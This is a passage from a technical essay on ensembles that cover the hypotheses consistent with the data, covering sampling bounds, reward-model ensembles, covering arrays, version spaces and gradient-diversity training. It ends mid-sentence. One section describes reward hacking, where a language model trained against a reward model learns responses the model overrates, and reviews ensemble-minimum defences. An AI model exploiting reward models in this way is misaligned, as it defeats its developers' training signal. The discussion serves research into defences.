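For the estimate to be within 0.1 of the true proportion with 95% confidence, we need 2 · exp(−0.02k) to be at most 0.05. This gives k ≥ ln(40)/0.02 ≈ 184.4, so 185 draws are enough. The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of draws works for a million subset rules or for the more than 2^(137 billion) monotone rules on forty features.

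The guarantee applies to one input chosen in advance, but extending it to many inputs takes relatively few additional draws. With 530 draws, we can be 95% confident that the estimates for a thousand inputs are all within 0.1 of the true values, and 876 draws are enough for a million inputs.

An accurate estimate can still miss rare hypotheses. For example, if an input has only ten of the twenty features, the only subset rules that output yes are the 1,023 that require no other features, about 0.1% of all the subset rules. There is an 83% chance that the 185 draws include none of them. The estimate is then zero, which is well within 0.1 of the truth, but someone using it to check whether any consistent hypothesis outputs yes would wrongly conclude that none does.

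The draws must also be fair, meaning that each hypothesis is drawn with the probability we think it deserves. This is easy for subset rules, since we can flip a coin for each feature and start again if no feature is chosen. There is no comparably simple way to draw from all the neural networks that fit a dataset, and training with new random seeds does not draw from them fairly. All 160 reseeded collage networks relied on the handwritten digit, so treating them as fair draws would suggest that nearly all the probability belongs to hypotheses that rely on it. Training more networks in the same way would make us more confident in that estimate without removing its bias.

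*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sampling idea to prove a theorem about human preferences. It studies ensembles of reward models, which score an AI system's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, but a single reward model has to pick one. Halpern and colleagues want the ensemble's members to split in the same proportions as the annotators.

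For each pair of responses, the ensemble's error is the difference between the weighted fraction of members that prefer the first response and the fraction of annotators who do. An ensemble is "ε-pairwise calibrated" if the average squared error over prompts and pairs is at most ε. For any ε > 0, there is provably an ensemble of at most 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, that meets this standard. If ε is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 members are enough for any number of annotators.

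To prove this, suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each one a member with exactly the same preferences. If a fraction p of all annotators prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared error of the sample fraction is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice of k annotators has an average squared error no larger than that. This takes 25 members rather than the 185 required by Hoeffding's inequality, because the bound here is on the average squared error, while the earlier calculation gave 95% confidence about a particular input.

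A small ensemble can even match the proportions exactly if its members are weighted. Ten responses to one prompt can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways but form only 45 pairs. Carathéodory's theorem states that if a point in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of any number of other points, it is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Halpern and colleagues apply this to the list of 45 proportions, one for each pair, which means that 46 rankings with suitable weights can reproduce them all. The same reasoning applies to redundant features. For any m target inputs, m + 1 weighted hypotheses are enough to reproduce the exact proportion of yeses on each of them, however many hypotheses fit the data.

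These results show that a small ensemble exists, but finding it can be hard. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an exactly calibrated ensemble, even for one prompt with all the proportions known. In practice, they train reward models one after another, fitting each to the remaining error. They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets. In many cases, two to four models matched how the annotators were divided better than any single deterministic reward model could, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

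Matching the proportions doesn't recover the hypotheses behind them. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. The annotators then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the responses B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. An ensemble calibrated to one population is equally calibrated to the other, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

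Halpern and colleagues also give a guarantee for removing outliers. For any β of at least 2, an outlier is a member whose rate of disagreement with annotators is more than β times that of the best possible reward function, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. Outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and there is an ensemble without them whose calibration error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². If ε is 0.0001 and β is 11, for example, removing the outliers raises the limit on typical error from one percentage point to eleven. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that shouldn't express extreme views, but it is a poor choice for a cautious system, which may need to keep an unusual hypothesis because it is the only one that predicts a disaster.

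### Covering pairs and small groups of features

Another standard requires only that, for any two features, one member uses the first and not the second, and another uses the second and not the first. With 100 features there are 9,900 ordered pairs, but nine members can cover them all.

Each feature has a set of members that use it, and the condition is that no feature's set is contained in another's. By Sperner's theorem, the largest possible number of such sets for k members is C(k, ⌊k/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half the members, rounding down. This is 70 for eight members and 126 for nine. With nine members, for example, each feature can be assigned a different group of four. Any two of these groups are the same size, so each contains a member that the other lacks. The number of members needed grows very slowly with the number of features, and 23 members are enough for more than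 a million features.

Adding a tenth member that uses every feature gives stronger coverage. For any two features, the tenth member uses both. Four of the other nine members use each feature, so at most eight use either one, and at least one member uses neither. The ensemble therefore contains all four combinations of using and ignoring each pair of features. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array of strength two. In a covering array of strength t, every pattern of using and ignoring any t features occurs in at least one member.

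For a fixed t, the number of members needed grows only with the logarithm of n. To see why, suppose we decide by coin flip whether each member uses each feature. A member then has a 7/8 chance of missing a particular pattern on three particular features, and N members all miss it with probability (7/8)^N. With 100 features there are about 1.29 million such patterns. When N reaches 106, the expected number of missed patterns falls below one, so some set of 106 members covers them all. For 1,000 features, 158 members are enough. Increasing t requires many more members. For groups of four among 100 features, the same calculation gives 279, and when t equals n the ensemble must contain all 2^n combinations.

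*Codes via Partitions* gives a definition that includes both these arrays and the covering codes above. For any s positions and any pattern on them, some string in the set must match the pattern in at least s − r places. Setting r to zero gives a covering array, and setting s to the full length gives a covering code. Much of the reduction in ensemble size therefore comes from considering only a few features at a time.

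Zuin and Veloso's estimate of 60,000 models is so large because each model used at most ten of the 100 features. If each model used a random half of the features, it would include any given four with probability 1/16, and 47 models would give the same 95% chance that at least one included all four. These models would be suitable for finding out whether the four features matter together, but probably not for making predictions from those four alone, because each would also use dozens of other features.

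We can stop a network from using a feature by hiding it, but the network may not use every feature we show it. Each member of the nine-member arrangement is supposed to use about 44 features, but because of simplicity bias, it might use only the easiest. The ensemble would then lack the coverage of a covering array, even though its feature assignments form one.

We can also define coverage by the members' outputs, not just by the features or rules they contain. An ensemble spans a set of hypotheses if every hypothesis's score is a weighted sum of the members' scores, which is one reason to search for orthogonal features. It brackets the set if, on every input, each hypothesis's output lies between the members' lowest and highest outputs.

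### Noticing an ambiguous input

How often a small ensemble flags ambiguous inputs depends on which inputs it receives. Suppose there are 100 redundant features and each of five members uses a different one. On a uniformly random pattern, all five members output yes with probability 1/32 and all output no with probability 1/32. The ensemble fails to flag only 6.25% of these inputs, even though no member uses the other 95 features.

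The ensemble does much worse on inputs that closely resemble the training data. If one randomly chosen feature is flipped in an input where all 100 agree, the members disagree only if that feature is one of the five they use, so 95% of these inputs go unflagged. It would take 95 single-feature members to reduce this to 5%. A random pattern is easy to catch because about half its features conflict with the other half, so even a small sample of features is likely to reveal the conflict.

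More complicated members can reverse these results. Suppose one member outputs yes only when the first fifty of a hundred features are all present, and another only when the other fifty are. If exactly one feature is missing, the two members disagree, so the pair flags every such input. On random patterns, both members almost always output no, so they flag practically nothing. They also both output no when only one feature is present. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

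The case of a single flipped feature is realistic. In the tank story, a cloudy day changes the brightness of the photographs but not the shape of the tanks. If the ensemble members used the hull, turret, gun, tracks and wheels, they would agree on every photograph taken in unusual weather. They would probably be right about the tanks, but they would not show that the training data also fit a rule based on brightness.

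Zuin and Veloso choose ensemble members by sampling many models that perform about equally well and grouping them by explanation, meaning a list of how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They then select models with contrasting explanations and different responses to altered test data, which is a sensible way to avoid filling a small ensemble with near-copies. They treat a prediction as risky when the members' votes are almost evenly split, and they take agreement as a sign that new data match the training distribution. Agreement can be wrong as a sign of this, since the five members in the example agree on 95% of the inputs with one flipped feature, none of which could have occurred in training.

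### Leaving the choice of features to chance

If nobody assigns features to the members, it may take many more members to include them all. Suppose each newly trained member uses one of 100 features, all equally likely. When j features are still missing, the next member uses one of them with probability j/100, so it takes 100/j more members on average to get a new one. The expected total is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519.

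This is known as the coupon-collector problem. The first 95 features take about 290 members on average, and the last five take another 228.

Training rarely makes all the features equally likely. If one easy feature is chosen half the time and the other 99 share the remaining probability equally, the expected number of networks needed to find all 100 rises to about 1,025. If the easy feature is chosen 99% of the time, it rises to more than 51,000. The imbalance may be even greater in the collage experiments, where none of the 160 networks used a tile other than the digit. If each network had even a 2% chance of doing so, there would have been a 96% chance of seeing at least one exception. If the true chance is zero, training more networks this way will never produce one that uses another tile.

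Random choice works much better when the features are about equally easy. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses "multi-view" data, in which each class has two features. A car, for example, can be recognised by its headlights or its wheels. Most images show both features strongly, but in a small fraction μ only one is strong, as when a car faces the camera and hides its wheels.

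Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer network trained on such data with many classes quickly learns one of the two features for nearly every class. The network's random starting weights determine which one. This feature is enough to classify most of the training images, which then have little further influence on the weights. The remaining images are too few for the network to learn the other feature from, so it memorises them using incidental noise. The network reaches perfect training accuracy, but its error on new images is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ because it misclassifies about half the images that show only one feature strongly.

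Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ. The number of networks required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of classes. A simplified calculation makes this plausible. Suppose each class has two features and each network is equally likely to learn either one. The probability that ten networks all miss a given feature is then 1/1,024. With 100 classes, there are 200 features, so the ten networks together would miss about 0.2 features on average.

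Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging the outputs of ten networks of a standard design raised accuracy from 71.66% to 76.85%. Training the sum of ten networks as a single model gave 68.88%, so the gain did not come from having a larger model. In another test, they gave networks only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one design, the accuracy of individual networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while the ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This suggests the channels contain overlapping information, which the ensemble can collect.

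The theorem gives reason to hope that a small ensemble can include a set of features, but it depends on favourable assumptions. It assumes that when one of a class's features is weak or missing, the other still points to the correct class, so the average can follow it. In the shifted collages, the vehicle can point clearly to the wrong class, and averaging the vehicle-based and digit-based predictions doesn't show which is right. The theorem also measures success only by accuracy, so it doesn't require the ensemble to contain different feature combinations.

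Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that a single network trained to match the ensemble's averaged outputs can reach the same low error. One model may therefore be enough for someone who wants only accuracy. But it has no members to compare, so it can't use disagreement between them to flag an input.

The same difference in purpose affects methods for deciding when to stop adding members. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen et al., 2024) estimates the error of a large majority vote from the average error and disagreement rate of only three trained classifiers. This is useful when new inputs resemble the labelled data used for the estimate. But on ordinary collages, the reseeded networks make almost no mistakes and so almost never disagree. The method would give no reason to train more, even though every network ignores the other three tiles.

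## When the extreme hypotheses are enough

An ensemble that contains only the extremes of the consistent set can reveal every disagreement within the set while omitting nearly all of its hypotheses. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, developed this idea for yes-or-no rules in a 1982 paper. He described the consistent set, which he called the version space, by two boundaries. S holds the most specific rules that fit the data, and G holds the most general. A rule is more general than another if it accepts every input the other accepts and at least one more.

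The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses the example of Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport only on certain days. A rule for predicting those days can require a particular value for any of six attributes of the day, which gives 973 possible rules. Aldo enjoyed the sport on three recorded days, all sunny and warm with a strong wind, but not on a fourth, which was rainy and cold with an equally strong wind. Six rules fit these records. The most specific requires sun, warmth and a strong wind, while the two most general require only sun and only warmth, respectively. The two general rules disagree about a warm, rainy day, so the records don't determine whether Aldo will enjoy it.

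### Two rules that find every disagreement

The simplest case has one rule on each boundary. Write 0 for no and 1 for yes, and suppose the consistent set contains a lowest rule L and a highest rule U, so that every consistent rule h satisfies

L(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ U(x)

on every input x. Consistent rules then disagree about x exactly when L and U do. If L(x) equals U(x), then h(x) lies between two equal numbers and must match them. If L(x) and U(x) differ, L and U are themselves two consistent rules that disagree.

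In a small example with three features, 110 denotes an input that has the first two but not the third. The training data label 000 as no, and both 110 and 111 as yes. Thirteen monotone rules fit these labels. The lowest requires both feature 1 and feature 2, and the highest requires at least one feature. A majority vote of the three features is one of the eleven rules in between.

| Unlabelled input | Lowest rule | Majority vote | Highest rule |
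|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | no | yes |
| 010 | no | no | yes |
| 001 | no | no | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | yes |
| 011 | no | yes | yes |

Two members are therefore enough to identify all five disputed inputs. A sandwich machine that must never serve anything unacceptable needs only the lowest rule, because that rule accepts a sandwich only if all thirteen rules do.

However, the pair does not show which rule is right. If the right rule is the majority vote, the lowest rule is wrong on two of the five inputs and the highest on three. Labelling disputed inputs can narrow down the thirteen rules, but no method of choosing which inputs to label guarantees finding the right rule before all five are labelled. Extreme hypotheses can be used to detect disagreement and guard against the worst case, even if the true hypothesis is not among them and they do not identify it.

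If any monotone rule fits the data exactly, there is a lowest such rule and a highest. The lowest accepts only the inputs that have all the features of some approved example. The highest rejects only the inputs whose features all appear in a single rejected example. In the n-feature example, the lowest rule requires every feature and the highest requires at least one. So for forty features, two members detect every disagreement among more than 2^(137 billion) monotone rules.

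A smaller class of hypotheses can need a larger ensemble. Suppose we allow only the subset rules on forty features. If an input has only feature 7, the only rule that accepts it is the one requiring feature 7 alone, so the ensemble must contain that rule. The same is true for each of the other thirty-nine features. Forty members are also enough, because any unseen pattern has some features and lacks others, so the single-feature rules disagree about it. The larger monotone class needs an ensemble of only two because it contains the rule "at least one feature", which is not a subset rule.

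In the n-feature example, the extreme rules do no better than a program that flags every pattern absent from the training data, because every unseen pattern is in the disagreement region. Extreme rules are more useful when some labels determine the labels of other inputs. If someone approves a sandwich with only twenty of the forty features, every monotone rule that fits must accept all 1,048,576 patterns that include those twenty. The lowest and highest rules then agree on all of these patterns, so nobody has to ask about them.

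### Finding a disagreement without listing the boundary

The subset rules that fit the data always have a single most specific member, but their general boundary can grow exponentially with the number of training examples. In 1988, David Haussler proved that the boundary can grow this fast, and he recalls the proof in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989).

Suppose a sandwich has twenty possible features, grouped into ten pairs. One approved sandwich has all twenty. Ten sandwiches were rejected, each missing both features of a different pair but having all the others. To fit these data, a subset rule must require at least one feature from every pair. The most general rules require exactly one from each, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. In total, 3^10 = 59,049 subset rules fit, since a rule can require the first feature of each pair, the second, or both.

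A fixed ensemble that flags every disputed input must contain all 1,024. If a sandwich has exactly one feature from each pair, the only fitting rule that accepts it is the one that requires those ten features. An ensemble without that rule would reject the sandwich unanimously and fail to flag it as disputed. With forty features in twenty pairs, the ensemble would need 1,048,576 members.

Yet it takes only a short calculation to find out whether the rules disagree about a particular sandwich. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, keeps the most specific boundary but replaces the general one with the list of negative examples. For subset rules, the check works like this:

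1. If the most specific rule accepts the new input, every fitting rule accepts it.
2. Otherwise, suppose for a moment that the input deserves a yes. Find the most specific rule that accepts it along with all the approved examples.
3. Test this rule on each negative example. If it accepts any of them, no fitting rule accepts the new input. If it rejects them all, the input is disputed.

If the new sandwich lacks both features of the third pair, for instance, the rule from step 2 cannot require either of them. It therefore accepts the negative example that lacks only that pair, so no fitting rule accepts the new sandwich. If the sandwich has at least one feature from every pair but not all twenty, some fitting rules accept it and others reject it. Ten comparisons are enough in either case. Hirsh proves that the general method takes time polynomial in the amount of data, even when the boundary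 it replaces is exponentially large.

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, then removed both boundaries. To test whether the rules that fit the training data disagree on an input, we can add the input to the data with the label yes and check whether any rule in the class fits, then do the same with the label no. The rules disagree exactly when some rule fits in both cases. Their later paper, *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (2004), proves that we can reason efficiently about a version space if and only if we can efficiently tell whether any rule in the class fits a set of examples. Halfspaces, for example, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, meet this condition.

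These results weaken the argument against small ensembles. Even if no small ensemble flags every disputed input, that may not matter, because a search procedure can use the training data to check on demand whether a given input is disputed.

But the search can be hard when scenes contain several objects. Haussler also studied this case, where a rule might require one large, shaded object and another that is small. Either object in a scene could be the one that meets either requirement. Even with two objects per scene and only yes/no attributes, both boundaries can grow exponentially. Deciding whether any rule fits is also NP-complete, so by the 2004 result no efficient shortcut exists unless P = NP.

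With neural networks, the same test would require training a network twice for every new input, once with each label. A large network can usually fit either label, in which case the test flags every input. If training fails to fit a label, some other setting of the weights might still fit it.

### The worst corner of a convex set

Many models output a score instead of a yes or no, and a cautious system needs to know the lowest score that any consistent hypothesis gives. Suppose the score of an input x is

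w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i and each hypothesis has its own weights w. Suppose also that the weights that fit the data form a convex set with finitely many corners, like a triangle or a cube. Every point in such a set is a weighted average of the corners. Because the score is linear in the weights, the score of any hypothesis is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, and an average cannot be below the lowest number in it. The lowest score therefore occurs at a corner, and so does the highest.

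The number of corners depends on the shape. If the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, the possible sets of weights form a simplex with n corners, each of which puts all the weight on a single feature. In the n-feature example, every such set of weights fits the training data, because each feature equals the label there and so does any weighted average of the features. With forty features, forty single-feature members therefore bracket an infinite family of weighted votes. This family includes the equal-weight vote, which is not a member of the ensemble.

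Now suppose that each weight can vary independently between its own lower and upper limits. The allowed weights form a box, which has 2^n corners, or about 1.1 trillion for forty features. An ensemble with one member per corner is out of the question, but it is also unnecessary. For a given input, we can find the minimum one feature at a time by choosing the lower limit wherever the feature's value is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative. If three features have the values 3, −2 and 4, and every weight lies between 1 and 2, the lowest possible score is

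1 × 3 + 2 × (−2) + 1 × 4 = 3.

With forty features, forty such choices give the minimum. If no feature is ever negative, the same corner gives the lowest score for every input, so one ensemble member can provide the worst-case score.

### Interactions, errors and unreachable extremes

These guarantees can fail when features interact. If nobody has labelled 111 in the three-feature example, the lowest and highest monotone rules still agree on yes, because any monotone rule that accepts 110 must also accept 111. But the rule "exactly one of features 1 and 3", an exclusive-or, fits the remaining data too, since it rejects 000 and accepts 110, and it rejects 111. Comparing the lowest and highest monotone rules would not reveal this possibility. Such rules can be realistic, since two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

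Adding interactions to the hypothesis class can make the worst case useless. Suppose a weighted vote on forty features also includes a term for each of the 780 pairs, which equals 1 when exactly one feature of the pair is present. All 780 terms are zero on the training inputs of the n-feature example, so the data don't constrain their weights. Even if each of these weights is limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, they can lower the score of an input that lacks just one feature by 3.9, because 39 of the terms equal 1. If a typical yes scores 1, the worst case puts this input far below the approved examples it closely resembles, so a system guided by the worst case would reject almost everything new.

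Interactions between the weights themselves can make a search that changes one weight at a time miss the minimum. Suppose a hypothesis has two settings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and gives some input the score 1 + a + b − 3ab. With both settings at 0, the score is 1. Raising only one of them to 1 increases the score to 2, so the search stops, but raising both reduces it to 0. The minimum is still at a corner, but finding it can require trying combinations of settings. With many settings and arbitrary pairwise interactions, finding the minimum is NP-hard. Neural networks have interactions of this kind because the weights in successive layers multiply one another.

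Tolerating errors can also remove the extremes. Suppose the approved examples are 110 and 011, and we accept any monotone rule that makes at most one mistake on them. The rule requiring features 1 and 2 makes one mistake, and so does the rule requiring features 2 and 3. But a rule below both could accept only 111, so it would get both examples wrong. The consistent set therefore has no lowest member. The textbook chapter also warns that Mitchell's algorithm performs poorly on noisy data. When a rule must fit every example, a single wrong label can eliminate the correct rule.

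Training may not find the extremes even when they exist. In the collage experiments, the small network did not learn to read the vehicle well. The lowest monotone rule for the collages requires the second class on all four tiles, but a network that cannot read the vehicle might require it on only the other three. Similarly, the search for the highest rule might produce one that accepts the second class on any of those three. These two rules would agree on two of the fourteen unseen patterns, the ones where only the vehicle differs from the other tiles.

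### Cautious choices between conflicting values

The same questions arise when the hypotheses concern what a person values and a system must act on them. In an AXRP interview, Stuart Armstrong argues that the number of possible extensions of a concept is always huge and growing, but that this isn't much of a problem. He notes that adding atoms to a room also multiplies the possible arrangements, yet physicists manage by simplifying or using statistics. For values, he suggests combining the possibilities conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of the candidate values.

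Taking logarithms gives each score diminishing returns. Suppose a system divides 100 hours between two aims, with a hours for the first and b for the second, and the outcome scores 2a under one hypothesis and b under the other. If it maximizes the sum of the scores, it spends all 100 hours on the first aim. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, it spends 50 hours on each, regardless of the factor of 2. Armstrong thinks people would usually accept such mixtures. For example, nobody knows the exact balance between liberty and the absence of pain, but he believes many different balances would lead to very good worlds.

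This seems right when the candidate values are compatible. Armstrong notes that a wish for paperclips is easy to combine with a wish for human flourishing, because there can be more of both. The number of hypotheses matters more when the candidate values compete for the same resource. If a hundred hypotheses each value a different use of the 100 hours, the logarithmic mixture gives each use one hour. With a trillion such hypotheses, it would give each use practically nothing.

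Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a problem that arises with only two hypotheses. Suppose he has always wanted a high bank balance. One hypothesis is that he always will, and the other is that he will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length. Both fit everything he has done so far. After the blockchain reaches that length, a balance of X is worth X under one hypothesis and −X under the other. These values add up to zero for every balance, so a system that adds them has no preference. A system that maximises the worst case would try to empty the account, because the lower of X and −X is highest when X is zero.

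Armstrong replied that he meant conservative combination as "more a placeholder than a full method", and he agreed that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values. His main answer was that there is no evidence for the reversal, since Filan has not talked of cashing out at a certain date or called money evil. Without some such hint, Armstrong would disregard the second hypothesis, just as people disregard "grue" when they study emeralds. He added that known human values don't suddenly reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to.

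Filan asked how a program could recognise a reversal without a reason. Armstrong suggested that odd hypotheses would tend to cancel out, because for every hypothesis in which a person suddenly stops valuing human life, there is another in which they suddenly value it twice as much. Filan objected that X and −X also cancel, which would leave a system that values nothing. Armstrong answered that the departures balance around the value the person has held so far, and compared the remaining difficulty to the general problem of induction.

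The arithmetic supports Armstrong if the hypotheses are spread evenly around the original value. The average of 0, X and 2X is X, and it remains X if we add −X and 3X. But adding them lowers the minimum from 0 to −100 when X is 100, so the even spread doesn't protect a system that goes by the minimum. Logarithms don't help either, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

Armstrong is therefore right that we can act cautiously despite a large number of hypotheses, but his approach must first exclude reversals like Filan's. He proposed scoring candidates on several criteria, including simplicity, the absence of random reversals, and agreement with what people want their own preferences to be like. He does not turn these criteria into a definite test in the interview. Too strict a filter could also exclude a real reversal, such as when a person who has always welcomed more medicine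 reaches a dangerous dose.

### Reward models as a practical test

Reward models provide a practical test of worst-case reasoning. When developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, it may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. One possible defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest score:

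R(q, a) = min over i of Rᵢ(q, a),

where q is the prompt, a is the response and Rᵢ is member i's score. If at least one member does not overrate a response, the minimum doesn't overrate it either.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The large model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared the ensemble's minimum score with its average score, and with the average minus a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble.

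In one test, Coste and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model produces n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. They went up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They saw no overoptimisation with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but they did with the average when some labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when all the labels were correct.

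Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate when the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They trained five base models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, making 25 reward models for each task and model size. They then compared ensembles whose members shared a base model with ensembles whose members came from different ones. For their largest models, the summary chosen as the best of several beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward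 model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a base model and 90% with an ensemble that did not, as judged by a larger reward model. These ensembles used the average of their members' scores. The researchers found that using the minimum was worse overall, though slightly better than the average on summaries at the smaller model sizes.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which ordinary training on preferences doesn't provide. Such training depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt doesn't affect the training loss. If one member's scores for a prompt are far below the others', the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble behaves like a single model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores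 in each pair toward zero.

The more serious failures came from errors that members shared. When the researchers trained a summariser for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This happened with every member of the ensemble and with their average. The minimum offers little protection here because all five scores are inflated. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. This happened with the average but with only three of the five members, so the minimum might have done better on lists than the average.

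The two studies differ in ways that may explain their conclusions. Coste and colleagues used artificial labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for specific recurring faults in the results. Both used reward models of at most three billion parameters in their ensembles, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. Halpern and colleagues built their 2025 reward ensembles to match disagreements among annotators, so they don't test whether taking the minimum reward prevents reward hacking.

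Both 2023 studies created their ensemble members by changing the random seed, which does not seek out extremes. Suppose one in ten of the reward models that fit the data would lower an answer's score for an unnecessary list. Even if training sampled evenly from all the models that fit, an ensemble of five would include none of these 59% of the time. The ensemble's minimum score would then not be the lowest among all the models that fit the data.

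## Training many models at once to rely on different features

Retraining a network with new random seeds does not encourage the copies to differ, and on the collages they all rely on the handwritten digit. A more direct approach is to train the models together with an objective that penalizes similarity between them. Researchers have mainly measured similarity by comparing either the models' input gradients, which show what each model responds to, or their predictions on unlabelled target data.

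### Penalising aligned gradients

In 2021, Teney and colleagues trained a collection of models f₁, …, f_M to minimise

Σᵢ (prediction error of fᵢ) + λ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₓ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x),

where x runs over the training examples, ∇fᵢ(x) is model i's input gradient at x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product of two gradients is large when both models respond strongly to the same pixels in the same direction. It is zero when they respond to entirely separate pixels.

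The reason for using gradients is that they predict what happens away from the training data. Near a training image x₀, a model's score for a new image x is approximately

f(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f(x₀).

Fitting the labels makes the first term about the same for every model, so if the models' gradients differ, their scores differ more as images become less like the training images. This method needs no target data.

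Teney and colleagues scored each collection of models on the collages by taking the best model's accuracy on each of the four test sets and averaging the four results. A collection whose models all rely only on the digit, and classify it perfectly, scores 62.5%. The upper bound on this score comes from networks trained on collages in which only one tile was informative.

| Models trained together | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
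|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| 8, with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 16, with penalty | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| 32, with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| 96, with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

The penalty works, since the same network now finds tiles it otherwise ignores. But twelve times as many models added less than five points, and 16 models did slightly worse than 8. The gains were smaller on photographs. In one dataset, the training photographs show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them in unusual ones, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 ordinary models scored 64.9%, the best of 8 penalised models 66.8%, and the best of 64 penalised models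 67.1%.

### Keeping the models to natural variation

Two models can have orthogonal gradients merely because each responds to a different isolated pixel, and images have far more pixels than meaningful features. In their 2022 follow-up, Teney and colleagues penalised the squared cosine of the angle between the models' gradients, which ignores the gradients' length. With this penalty alone, even 1,024 models reached an average of only 71.9% on the collages, where the ceiling was now 85.5%.

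They then added an "on-manifold" constraint, which discourages models from responding to changes that natural images don't undergo. It has three steps:

1. Learn from unlabelled images how such images vary. The researchers did this with principal component analysis, keeping 24 directions that accounted for about 85% of the variance, or with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers (24 here) and reconstructs it.
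2. At each training image, project the model's gradient onto the directions in which images vary.
3. Penalise the squared length of whatever the projection removed, ‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖².

The projection removes nearly all the length of a gradient concentrated on one pixel, because images rarely differ in only one pixel, but it keeps most of the length of a gradient that follows the strokes separating a zero from a one. With the autoencoder version, eight models averaged 76.2%. Their gradients covered whole regions of the image, even though the network's design included no information about which pixels were neighbours.

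Two further steps closed most of the remaining gap. Teney and colleagues assigned each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there, hid the other pixels from that model, and continued training without the penalties. This raised the average to 84.8%. They then picked pairs of models that did well on labelled images from outside the training distribution, and trained a new model on the pixels belonging to either one. After three rounds the average was 85.4%, almost exactly the ceiling. (The paper lists these results under eight models, but its text says that the merging used 24.)

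This is a large reduction from 1,024 models, but part of it comes from extra information. The unlabelled images in step 1 included the test collages, in which the tiles vary independently.

Any number of models from 4 to 24 gave excellent results, and the method broke down above 24. Covering four tiles with one model each requires at least four models. The upper limit fits the estimate that the collages vary along about 24 dimensions, but the researchers had also set the projection to 24 dimensions, which allows only 24 orthogonal gradients whatever the true dimension of the data. A breakdown at 24 with a 40-dimensional projection would be stronger evidence that the dimension of the data sets the limit.

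A similar limit appears on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images in which models train on tissue from some hospitals and classify tissue from another. Teney and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and fitted only linear classifiers to the features it extracted. An ordinary classifier scored 68.4% at the new hospital, while the best of 12 trained with both constraints scored 81.6%. The fixed network was evidently extracting useful features that its own classifier did not use. Gains stopped at about 10 to 14 models, close to the estimated 12 dimensions of the extracted features.

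### Penalising shared information between predictions

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, compares what the models predict instead of what they respond to. The members are output heads on one shared network. All heads learn the training labels, and the full objective is

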